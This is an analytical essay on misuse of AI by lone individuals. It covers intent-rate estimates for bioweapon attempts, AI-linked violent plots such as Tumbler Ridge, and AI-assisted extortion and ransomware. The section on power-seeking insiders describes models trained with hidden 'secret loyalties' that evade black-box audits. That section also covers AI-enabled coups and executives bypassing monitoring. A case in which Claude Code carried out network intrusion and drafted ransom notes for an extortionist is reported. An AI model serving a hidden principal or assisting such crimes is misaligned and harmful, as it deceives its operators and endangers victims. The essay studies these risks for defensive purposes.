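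For the fourth method, 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters estimated what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make a weapon to kill more than 10,000 people. Two respondents' answers implied one person in a thousand. Even among the world's roughly 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates and enough money, that would mean 150 attempts a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and gives the survey less weight than the past cases.

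The appendix averages the incident and belief methods to get one person in a billion making an attempt each year, or 0.001 per million, with a 90% interval from 0.0002 to 0.02. But the main text uses 0.03 per million for science and engineering graduates, which is thirty times as high and above the top of that interval. Twenty million graduates would make an attempt about every 20 months at the higher rate, and about every 50 years at the lower one. Righetti's full risk model uses the higher rate. Because the model multiplies its factors, using the lower rate would reduce the risk from this group thirtyfold.

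Righetti gives laboratory biologists with doctorates a rate ten times higher again, 0.3 per million, because they know the option exists, they are more likely to try something they could actually do, and Ivins was one of them. The survey respondents also thought these biologists far more likely to try. There are so few of them that even this rate implies only about one attempt every 22 years.

### How long people keep trying

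A month of effort is unlikely to be enough for a novice, so it matters how many would-be attackers continue past the first month. Righetti estimates that about half give up each time the effort required doubles. Of the people who put in one month, roughly 1/*t* are therefore still working after *t* months. That leaves about a third after three months, 16% after six, 8% after a year and 4% after two years.

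The evidence for this comes from small sets of cases that Hadshar reviewed individually. In 13 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots, 38% of the plotters persisted for at least six months and 23% for at least a year. In 14 lone-wolf plots since 9/11, mostly with explosives, 33% persisted for six months and 7% for a year. The survey respondents expected between 5% and 8% of lone attackers to persist for a year. Righetti also compared the curve with the rates at which people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions, but only to check whether it was absurd.

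The case files could understate or overstate how long plotters persist. Many plots ended because police arrested the plotter, who might otherwise have continued for years, but people who try for a month and lose interest probably never appear in a case file. Another study that Righetti cites found an average of 1,900 days between a lone attacker's first preparatory act and arrest. That is much longer than the curve would suggest, though nobody knows how much work the attackers did in that time. "Half per doubling" is therefore a reasonable summary of thin evidence, but the true share that continues through each doubling could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

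Persistence also affects how much AI could add. Righetti gives an example with invented numbers, in which ten people will each work for one month and two of them will go on to three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow enough attempts to reach 50%. The expected number of successes is:

8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8

If AI lets everyone fit three months of attempts into one month, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number of successes rises to five. The eight who would have given up get further before they do, even though nobody has become more determined or more malicious.

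For the same reason, modest help might change little. Using the survey's median answers, Righetti calculates that 85% of successes by science graduates would come from people who work for at least six months, and 63% from people who work for a year or more. An AI that mainly helps these people would help only a very small group. To make a large difference, it would have to enable success within three to six months, by which time most novices have quit.

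### What the records miss

Public records certainly leave out some attempts. US law enforcement agencies have no general duty to report a plot they stopped, and they may prefer to keep quiet about it. The gap might be large for ricin, a poison. The public record contains about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, at least thirty times as many. These specialists have access to better information, but outsiders can't check their opinion.

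An undercount of that size would close the gap between the intent rates in the appendix and the main text. But ricin doesn't spread, and nobody has shown that epidemic plots go unrecorded at the same rate. With today's populations, the higher rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year across all three of Righetti's groups, or nearly 80 in thirty years. But few terrorists are publicly known to have sought biological weapons for mass murder, and those few concentrated on agents that don't cause epidemics. So either almost every attempt goes unnoticed or the rates are too high.

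The first possibility is somewhat plausible, because if half of these people give up within two months, many would have done little more than read, buy some equipment and fail. Still, the rates in the main text seem more likely to be too high than too low.

Averages over several decades can also hide sudden changes, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half the attackers had no personal link to a group. Some studies find that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation, so one widely reported biological attack might prompt others. However, research cited by Righetti found that COVID-19 did not seem to make Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, although lone attackers might react differently.

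Even a complete historical record would leave much of the uncertainty. Suppose one analyst thinks the chance of an attack each year is one in 1,000 and another thinks it is one in 10,000. The first would put the chance of fifty years without an attack at about 95%, and the second at about 99.5%. Fifty years without an attack would therefore favour the second estimate by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1, though the two estimates differ tenfold. Righetti expects further research to reduce uncertainty about the intent rate less than uncertainty about the other numbers in the model. Government agencies with secret files may be able to estimate the rate more precisely.

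### The FBI's count of nihilistic extremists

The FBI's category of nihilistic violent extremism does not fully make up for the shortage of data, because its full definition requires a political, social or religious goal as well as hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse.

The term reached the public through the case of Nikita Casap in March 2025. The terrorism researcher Jacob Ware told Lawfare that this was its first appearance in court documents, while Just Security counts it as the second. According to Ware, Casap murdered his parents as part of a plan to kill President Trump. Investigators also found ties to the Order of Nine Angles, a group that mixes occultism with Nazi ideas. Killing a president for reasons connected with a race war is a political aim, which is different from wanting everyone dead.

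The FBI's published figures on nihilistic extremism are large but hard to reconcile. In September 2025 the bureau's director, Kash Patel, told senators that it had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them were nihilistic, according to The Signal's *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (2025). That December the FBI reported more than 350 investigations connected to nihilistic groups such as 764, an online network that blackmails children, according to NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). In 2026 Patel testified to the Senate that nihilistic and anarchist extremists were the greatest domestic extremist threat and that new cases were steadily increasing.

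FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases by November 2026, up about 85% that year, according to Prokerala's *US* (2026). If the percentage refers to pending cases, there were about 800 at the start of the year, more than twice the December figure. The earlier count may have covered only cases tied to organised networks. The Daily Wire also cited an FBI figure of a 490% rise in arrests during fiscal year 2025, but did not give the initial number of arrests.

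Some of the growth probably comes from the FBI looking harder. It created the label only recently and now has a dedicated unit of counterterrorism staff and specialists in crimes against children. The figures also count investigations, and a person under investigation may never have attacked anyone.

1,474 cases among the 210 million Americans of working age is about seven per million, thousands of times the intent rate in Righetti's appendix, but the two numbers measure different things. Most of what the FBI has described publicly about these networks is the coercion of children, typically aged 10 to 17, into harming themselves or producing abusive material. None of the published totals separates those suspects from people who took a step towards killing large numbers of strangers, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic.

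## Reported cases of individuals misusing AI

The FBI's published totals do not show how many suspects used AI. The EU police agency Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence at all, because definitions differ and some of the acts count as ordinary crime (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). Evidence about AI use therefore comes from individual cases, described in police statements, court filings and AI companies' reports on customers they have banned.

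### Violent plots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected cases of extremists who used AI to prepare violence. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (October 2026) counts at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 and analyses twelve. It excludes the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. Two months before it was published, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the possible planning but have released few details.

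Eleven plots in 22 months is an average of one every two months across two continents. For comparison, Europol counted 45 completed, foiled and failed terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Those attacks killed six people, and most were the work of lone actors or small, self-initiated cells using simple methods.

The EU total fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 while chatbots spread. The fall is only weak evidence that chatbots don't help terrorists, because local events can easily change a total this small. Italy alone had eleven of the 45 attacks, all left-wing or anarchist. ICCT's count is a minimum, since it includes a plot only if investigators find the chat logs and somebody makes them public.

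*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a sharp upward trend. Plotters would use chatbots more every year even if the chatbots didn't help them, because chatbot use is growing generally. It matters more whether AI let plotters do anything they couldn't otherwise have done. Kempkey and colleagues, who draw on Broekaert and Webber's cases, find limited evidence that AI improved the results much beyond what older methods would have achieved. One of the cases is the New Orleans truck attack of January 2025, which killed 14 people and used a method that requires little expertise.

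Two other reviews reach similar conclusions. In September 2025, the analyst David Wells, whom Kempkey and colleagues cite, found no publicly known case of AI giving terrorists a capability they would have struggled to get elsewhere. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, published in the journal CTC Sentinel in May 2026, finds gains in efficiency rather than new capabilities. It attributes this partly to terrorists' preference for tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Chatbots are cheap, but they make things up and can leave records that police can use.

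### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, uses a "but-for" standard: it includes a case only if the specific harm would not have happened without an AI system.

The explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 probably fails this test. According to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (2025), the man responsible was a highly decorated soldier. He shot himself just before the vehicle blew up, and seven bystanders had minor injuries. According to logs released by the police, he had consulted ChatGPT on 27 December. The answers were reportedly general and available from other public sources. The database's editors doubted that the case met their standard but included it because it was one of the first prominent attacks with a reported link to generative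 AI. A soldier with his experience could very likely have managed without the chatbot, though it may have saved him some time.

The anti-natalist who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic in May 2025 had a motive much closer to nihilism. In a recording, he complained that nobody had got his consent before bringing him into existence. He blew up a car outside the clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. Prosecutors later charged a man who shared his views with supplying materials. By their account, the bomber asked an AI chat program about explosives three days before the man came to stay, and the two then experimented together. The man died in custody before a court could test the allegations.

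If the prosecutors were right, the bomber had a human helper, materials and several months to prepare. Information about explosives was also available long before chatbots, so the attack would probably have happened even without the AI program. The program may have given the two men an answer they could not have found otherwise, but nothing made public so far suggests it did.

The Tumbler Ridge case is harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the small British Columbia town killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school and wounded 27 other people before killing herself. ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026) reports that she had exchanged 29,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government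 are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of the published detail comes from the plaintiffs' amended complaint of December 2026, and no court has yet tested its allegations.

Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account after she had discussed gun violence and outlined an idea for bombing a shopping centre. She had told ChatGPT that she wanted to kill more people than the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168. Employees whose job was to look for threats saw the conversation and suggested telling the Canadian police, but the company did not. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the shooting allege that it rejected two such recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its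 threshold for contacting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting them.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter continued her conversations with ChatGPT on a second account after her first was closed. The complaint describes exchanges ranging from elaborate shooting scenarios to help with making a gun accessory, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT rejected her prompts more than 1,800 times (about one refusal for every sixteen messages) and urged her 500 times to seek professional help.

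She probably did not need AI to carry out the shooting. She told the chatbot that she owned a large gun collection, and school shootings predate chatbots. The plaintiffs' main argument concerns her intent. They claim that the fantasies she acted out online fed her "fixations" until she began planning real violence.

If chatbots encourage some people to carry out attacks, the usual definition of uplift misses part of the danger. Uplift measures what a person can do with AI, but encouragement would increase the number of attempts without making anyone more capable. A British case raised this possibility. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested a man with a crossbow at Windsor Castle. He had talked to an AI "girlfriend" about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth.

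Neither case is conclusive. The Tumbler Ridge killer may have been heading towards violence anyway. In the month when the violent role-play began, she was already showing the chatbot photographs of cuts she had made on herself and suggesting that she might be a sadist. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that people become terrorists through a messy social process and that technology alone is seldom the cause. That argument rests largely on research into people who join movements, so it may apply less well to a teenager who spends a year talking to a chatbot.

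The case is also relevant to the fear that AI will give people who want to commit mass killings the means to do so. If her messages were sincere, she wanted to kill more than 168 people. After more than a year of using ChatGPT, she killed eight, with guns. The chatbot did not give her a way to kill as many people as she wanted. However, this is only one person, and there is no sign that she worked seriously on anything more destructive. Her use of a company's chatbot also provided eight months' warning, which would not have happened if she had used a library book.

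### Groups have stayed conventional too

Organised groups might get more out of AI than individuals, since they have more people to try out what it suggests. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

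In Nigeria, former members of Boko Haram told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Jülich that they used chatbots heavily, including to improve their explosives. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

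Jülich describes the group's use of AI as still conventional, although some former members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Practical difficulties and a preference for familiar methods probably explain more of this restraint than chatbot refusals do, because about a third of the 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested gave answers it judged helpful to terrorists. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as still to come.

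### Crime for profit

People who misuse AI for money have got more out of it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes a single operator who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The operator threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped find weak points, break into networks and choose what to steal. It also used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes.

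This case resembles that of the indebted programmer imagined in the first section, except that this person attacked 17 organisations rather than one hospital group. AI seems to have helped mainly by increasing the number of attacks one person could carry out. Breaking into one network by hand and reading through the stolen files could take a skilled person weeks, which is why extortion gangs divide the work among specialists. The size of the demands is a poor guide to the criminal's income, because victims often refuse to pay or negotiate a lower ransom.

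The same report described a seller in Britain who offered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have built the important parts without Claude. If so, the case comes closer to passing the but-for test than any of the violent ones. AI greatly increased the seller's ability to write malware, but the customers gained little beyond one more supplier, because criminals with no technical skill could already rent ready-made ransomware from established gangs.

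In February 2026 Amazon's security staff reported that a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls across more than 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker had limited skills, relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a victim had better defences. Amazon concluded that an operation of this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. The report is useful partly because Amazon was watching the attacks, whereas an AI developer mostly sees what its own customers type.

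In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used generative AI to create malware. He told investigators that he had hoped to make money from ransomware and had thought AI could do anything. The malware had no known victims.

AI can also make a fraud profitable by supplying large amounts of cheap material. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with collecting more than $10 million in streaming royalties through AI-generated songs and automated listeners. They alleged that he needed hundreds of thousands of songs because billions of plays of a few songs would have attracted attention. Accomplices allegedly supplied the songs, so he was not strictly acting alone. The money came from a pool that would otherwise have gone to other musicians, each of whom lost very little.

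OpenAI and Google publish similar reports, but most of their cases involve state-backed hackers or organised scam operations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and that it had found no new offensive abilities coming from its models. It estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as to run them. Google reported in November 2025 that illegal AI tools were on sale in criminal forums and lowered the skill buyers needed.

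*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* concluded in May 2026 that AI had still not significantly disrupted the cybercrime business. It nevertheless ranked attacks by hostile states and organised criminal networks as potentially far more likely and more damaging than AI-enabled terrorism. Neither judgement is about people working alone. A person who can now do the work of a small gang could seriously harm 17 victims without adding much to the total amount of cybercrime, because the gangs are still operating.

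### Why profit and violence have diverged

The thief can do nearly all of the work on a computer, and so can the AI. Failed attempts also waste little time. The attacker Amazon described could try a password on one firewall, fail and try the next a moment later, and would know at once when something worked. A model that is often wrong is still useful for this kind of work, because the operator can throw away the bad answers.

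A violent attacker usually gets one attempt. The attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge all died during their attacks, so none could learn from what went wrong. They also needed weapons or materials that a chatbot could describe but not supply. In Sandberg and Nelson's multi-step model, AI improves nearly every step of an extortion campaign but perhaps only one or two steps of a bombing.

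Motive explains part of the difference. A criminal who wants money has a reason to adopt anything that brings in more victims, and will keep going for as long as it pays. Many of the young people whom police now call nihilistic extremists want attention from a small online audience, and a knife can be enough to get it. Cook describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three fellow students in 2025. He is alleged to have sent a manifesto to WhatsApp groups and filmed the stabbings on Snapchat. He also wanted a follower to keep a copy of the footage until he got out of custody. The manifesto mentioned doing something "significant" and "exciting", and nothing in it required an unusual weapon.

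Profit-driven misuse is common, and its victims mostly lose money or privacy, or face weeks of disruption, though an attack on a hospital or an emergency service could kill. Nihilistic violence with any known link to AI is rare, but a single case can kill eight people. Neither has caused harm near the scale that worries Bostrom.

The extortion cases show that one person with little training can carry out a long technical project when an AI model handles most of the steps. Amodei fears that the same will become true of biology. How far the comparison holds depends on the laboratory work, where an attacker can't make hundreds of cheap attempts in an afternoon.

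### Cases that never become public

A list of attackers who used chatbots can't show how much the chatbots helped, because it leaves out the plotters who didn't use them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people plot an attack and that half of all people their age use chatbots for everyday questions. About 50 of the plotters will have relevant chat logs even if AI doesn't help them. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to compare how often plotters succeed with and without it, counting those who gave up. Even this comparison could mislead if the more capable plotters also used AI more.

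AI companies see more misuse of their systems than anyone else, but they choose which cases to publish. They have an incentive to report criminals they banned, which makes them look vigilant, rather than customers they failed to stop, which invites lawsuits. Much of what is known about the Tumbler Ridge messages, for example, comes from the plaintiffs. The companies also catch only the misuse they recognise, so their reports probably include too many careless criminals and too few who looked like ordinary programmers. The number of published cases is a poor guide to the trend in misuse, since it may rise simply because companies have hired more investigators.

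Open-weight models leave an even larger gap, because the developer can't see how they are used and the police will find out only if they seize the machine. If cautious criminals move to these models as the models improve, company reports could show misuse falling while it was growing.

The lack of any known AI-assisted epidemic attack is also only weak reassurance. Righetti's higher rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year to make an epidemic virus, or roughly ten in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability that all ten would fail is about 90%. If AI had raised the chance to 10% for every attempt, that probability would still be about 35%. Four years without an attack therefore favour the 1% figure by only about 2.6 to 1, and by less if models became useful for this work only recently. At Righetti's lower rate, four years without an attack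 would be almost no evidence for either figure.

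## Individuals who seek power, including insiders

There is no public case of anyone using AI to try to take over a government, so the example of the dismissed army officer with his two friends and many AI agents has no real counterpart yet, unlike those of the programmer and the attackers. Amodei nevertheless worries more about people using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to destroy. He mostly has in mind large, established actors such as states and AI companies, but a person in a senior post at one of these organisations could use its AI systems for private ends. That person would still count as a malicious individual acting alone, because the organisation doesn't know about the plan and wouldn't support it.

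### Who reaches the top

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, made the best-known argument that the wrong people tend to end up in such posts. They use four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with no interest in morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
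- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, without guilt or empathy.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's suffering.

Everyone falls somewhere on each scale, and Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if they score high on at least some of them. They suggest that such people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because they want power more than others do and perhaps because the traits help them get it. Some later writing on AI wrongly treats this suggestion as an established correlation.

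If the claim is true, the people most willing to abuse a powerful AI system are unusually likely to be near one. Amodei takes comfort from the idea that people who want to kill on a huge scale usually lack the ability, but the opposite would be true of people who want power.

The historical evidence comes mainly from dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' loved ones to watch. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again. Personality seems to have made some difference to what such rulers did, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm.

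But people remember these dictators because of their atrocities. A fair test would also count the rulers with the same traits who committed no atrocities on that scale, and the atrocities that happened under rulers with ordinary personalities. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They also accept that power corrupts, that people reluctant to betray a colleague don't survive in the politics of violent and unstable countries, and that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personality.

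Psychological studies find that people who score high on dark traits are more inclined towards political extremism, high-stakes lying and extreme risk-taking. But most measures are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person who wants high office can lie. Much of the research on psychopathy also uses prison inmates, who are people who got caught. One standard checklist has twenty items in two groups. The first roughly covers cruelty and manipulation, and the second covers impulsiveness and anger. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second, which would keep them out of prison and therefore out of the studies. *Reimagining malevolence* likewise warns that current tests identify the most visibly harmful people, who may not be the most harmful.

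Knowing someone personally isn't a much better way to detect dark traits. After Truman met Stalin, he thought Stalin would keep his agreements. According to *What is malevolence*, some people don't realise that a person with sincere moral convictions can also have dark traits. And many people who want power would score normally on every test.

### Preferences, willingness and resources

Later work on who might misuse highly capable AI therefore goes beyond personality and profiles people by what they want, how willing they are to use extreme methods to get it, and what money, talent and computing power they can draw on. It grades preferences by how directly they lead to catastrophe. A wish for human extinction ranks highest, a wish to start a global war ranks lower, and an excessive desire to win elections ranks near the bottom.

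On this scale, the technician who wants everyone dead is far more dangerous than the officer who wants to be president. But the officer could do more lasting damage than his place on the scale suggests. Althaus and Baumann fear that a dictator with advanced AI could make his rule permanent, whereas every dictator so far has been mortal and has depended on the loyalty of his guards.

Resources can change faster than preferences or willingness. An engineer who gains access to an unreleased model goes from having few resources to having a great many in one day, without any change in character. Preferences can also change while resources stay the same, as when someone who has had access for years adopts a radical ideology. A well-meaning employee might even leak a model because they worry that the company is becoming too powerful, and so hand it to people with worse intentions. Profiles like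 these help in deciding whom to watch, but not in estimating how likely any of these cases is.

### Doing without accomplices

People who seize power have always needed other people's cooperation. Amodei points out that even autocracies can be only so repressive while they need people to carry out their orders, because there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Large undertakings also need many people. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million.

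Each accomplice could also expose the plot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coup needs the help of 50 people and that each has an independent 5% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that nobody raises it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance that nobody raises it is about 77%.

In practice, accomplices don't decide independently. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken control of a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. So AI might add little to a plotter's chances in countries where small groups of officers can already do this, and would add most where a plotter now has to win over many reluctant people.

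*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could use AI to seize power. Its concerns are AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest models.

In the simplest method, a government might openly train its military AI to follow the head of state instead of the law. A coup often depends on whether generals refuse illegal orders, but armed drones built to obey the president personally would carry out those orders. Anyone allowed to read the drones' specifications could see this arrangement, however, so a parliament could object before the army bought them.

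A hidden loyalty is harder to object to. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, whom they call the principal, could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, such a loyalty could be active all the time or only after a specific trigger, and it could produce one fixed action or leave the model to judge what would help its principal. A model that made such judgements while working in a ministry could give sound advice for years and bias only the few decisions that mattered to its principal.

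There is some evidence for this concern. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They also report that one leading model in public use systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model used by the public can give one person's views special weight, but it is far from a coup. Consulting someone's opinions is different from serving their interests, and a model could learn to do this without anyone having planned it.

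Insiders could also gain power through exclusive access to a model, without tampering with it. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If one company automated its own research and pulled far ahead, the few people in charge of its best system could have better strategic advice, better hackers and more skilled labour than any government. It is disputed whether any company will ever gain such a lead, and the same article lists reasons it might not happen, including strong commercial competition and a growing number of companies at the frontier.

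An outsider like the officer would need another method, such as hacking into military systems that already run on AI. Even a successful coup would give him control of only one government.

### Why the insider is a different problem

Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, judges that nation states and company leaders are best placed to plant a hidden loyalty. Senior executives can access the training systems and versions of a model that do not refuse requests, and they may be able to bypass the company's security and monitoring. They would also be among the last people to be replaced by automation.

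Most safeguards against the programmer or the technician do little to stop a senior insider who seeks power. An identity check only confirms who he is, and the people who vet him at the company may report to him. He doesn't need to get around a model's refusals if he can use a version that has none.

Someone seeking power also gains when fewer other people have the technology, and this is the main argument against responding to misuse by concentrating access. For someone who wants to start a plague, it makes little difference who else has a good model. Each additional person with access is another person who might try, so limiting access reduces the risk. Someone who wants to rule has opponents, and his chances depend on how much better his AI is than theirs. Amodei thinks that defences against AI-run drones, hacking and propaganda will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful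 AI. A rule that limited the strongest models to two companies and one ministry would make a plague less likely but might make a coup easier.

Several competing holders of advanced AI who can check one another would protect against individuals who seek power better than either a monopoly or unrestricted access would. If anyone can download a model, the officer's opponents get it, but so does the technician, and a person with a huge data centre can still run far more copies than the opponents can. Banerjee suggests a version of this in which a government uses models from several companies to check each other's work, since a secret loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to exist in its rivals' models. This fails if one actor infiltrates every company or if one company gets far ahead of the others, and he thinks it is more likely than not that one company will get far ahead.

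### Whether the old checks would hold

The obvious objection is that ambitious people have been trying to seize power for thousands of years and others usually stop them. 80,000 Hours accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that today's powerful people would fight hard to keep their position. Nearly everyone has an interest in preventing one person from taking over, including the rivals best able to prevent it. Amodei adds that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an executive would have to do to take over would be illegal or at least highly suspicious.

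One counterargument is that these checks work only while people are needed. Clerks can refuse to process an order, soldiers can stay in barracks, and workers can strike. If AI systems do the clerks' and soldiers' jobs, clerks and soldiers can no longer stop a plot by refusing to take part. Amodei worries that even democracies' safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on their own citizens could fail, because AI tools need so few people to operate them. Rivals might also not notice the plot in time if the plotter controls the systems that brief them.

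I find the reply convincing for a world in which armies and ministries already run largely on AI, but much less so for the present. Until then, anyone trying to seize power will still need accomplices who might refuse, so the long record of democracies without coups remains good evidence. This check will weaken only as fast as governments give AI the jobs of people who could refuse, and governments can decide which jobs to hand over.

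### Why there is no rate

Righetti could start from 13 recorded attempts to obtain biological agents. There are no recorded AI-enabled seizures of power, so the evidence is indirect. The dictators are an analogy. Personality research measures traits and attitudes, but nobody has followed a sample of high scorers to see how many attempt a coup. Ordinary coups are numerous enough to count, but most are carried out by officers with troops in countries with weak institutions, so they are a poor reference class for an executive who controls an AI model.

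Scenario analysis shows how something could happen, but not how often it would. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores various catastrophes from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of permanent ruin. He rates a totalitarian takeover as low in plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare, and as moderate to high in severity. He says the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement". They also cover whole states and ideologies, so they provide little evidence about individuals. He started from a 2019 survey of researchers, whose median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

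The size of the group is the closest thing to a useful number. Banerjee counts about 25 people who would be high-priority suspects if a model were secretly loyal to someone, or 500 to 2,000 if all the technical insiders are included. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them by name, which is impossible with millions of anonymous customers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of adults have highly elevated dark traits. The chance that a random group of 25 adults includes at least one such person is about 22%. For a group of 25 people at the top, the chance is about 53% if people with these traits are three times as likely as others to get there. To estimate the rate of attempts to take power, we would also need to know how many of these people would try when they had a good chance of succeeding. We can't get that figure from history, because nobody has counted the people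 who had the same traits and opportunity but didn't try.

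## Controlled trials of how much AI helps a novice

Researchers can test whether AI gives an untrained person the technical skills that an attack might need. Until recently, most of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers by itself. In an article for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

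A benchmark doesn't test the person using the AI, who has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the steps by hand. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and laboratory skill, says that, similarly, you can't judge how well someone will drive from whether they've memorised the manual.

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers recruit people with little training, randomly assign each of them to work with or without AI, set both groups the same tasks and compare the results. They assign people randomly because those who already use AI may also be more capable than those who don't. If the groups are large enough, any sizeable difference in success is probably due to the AI.

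### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, run by Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

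Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that can't replicate by itself. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

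Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed each of them, except the last step in cloning.

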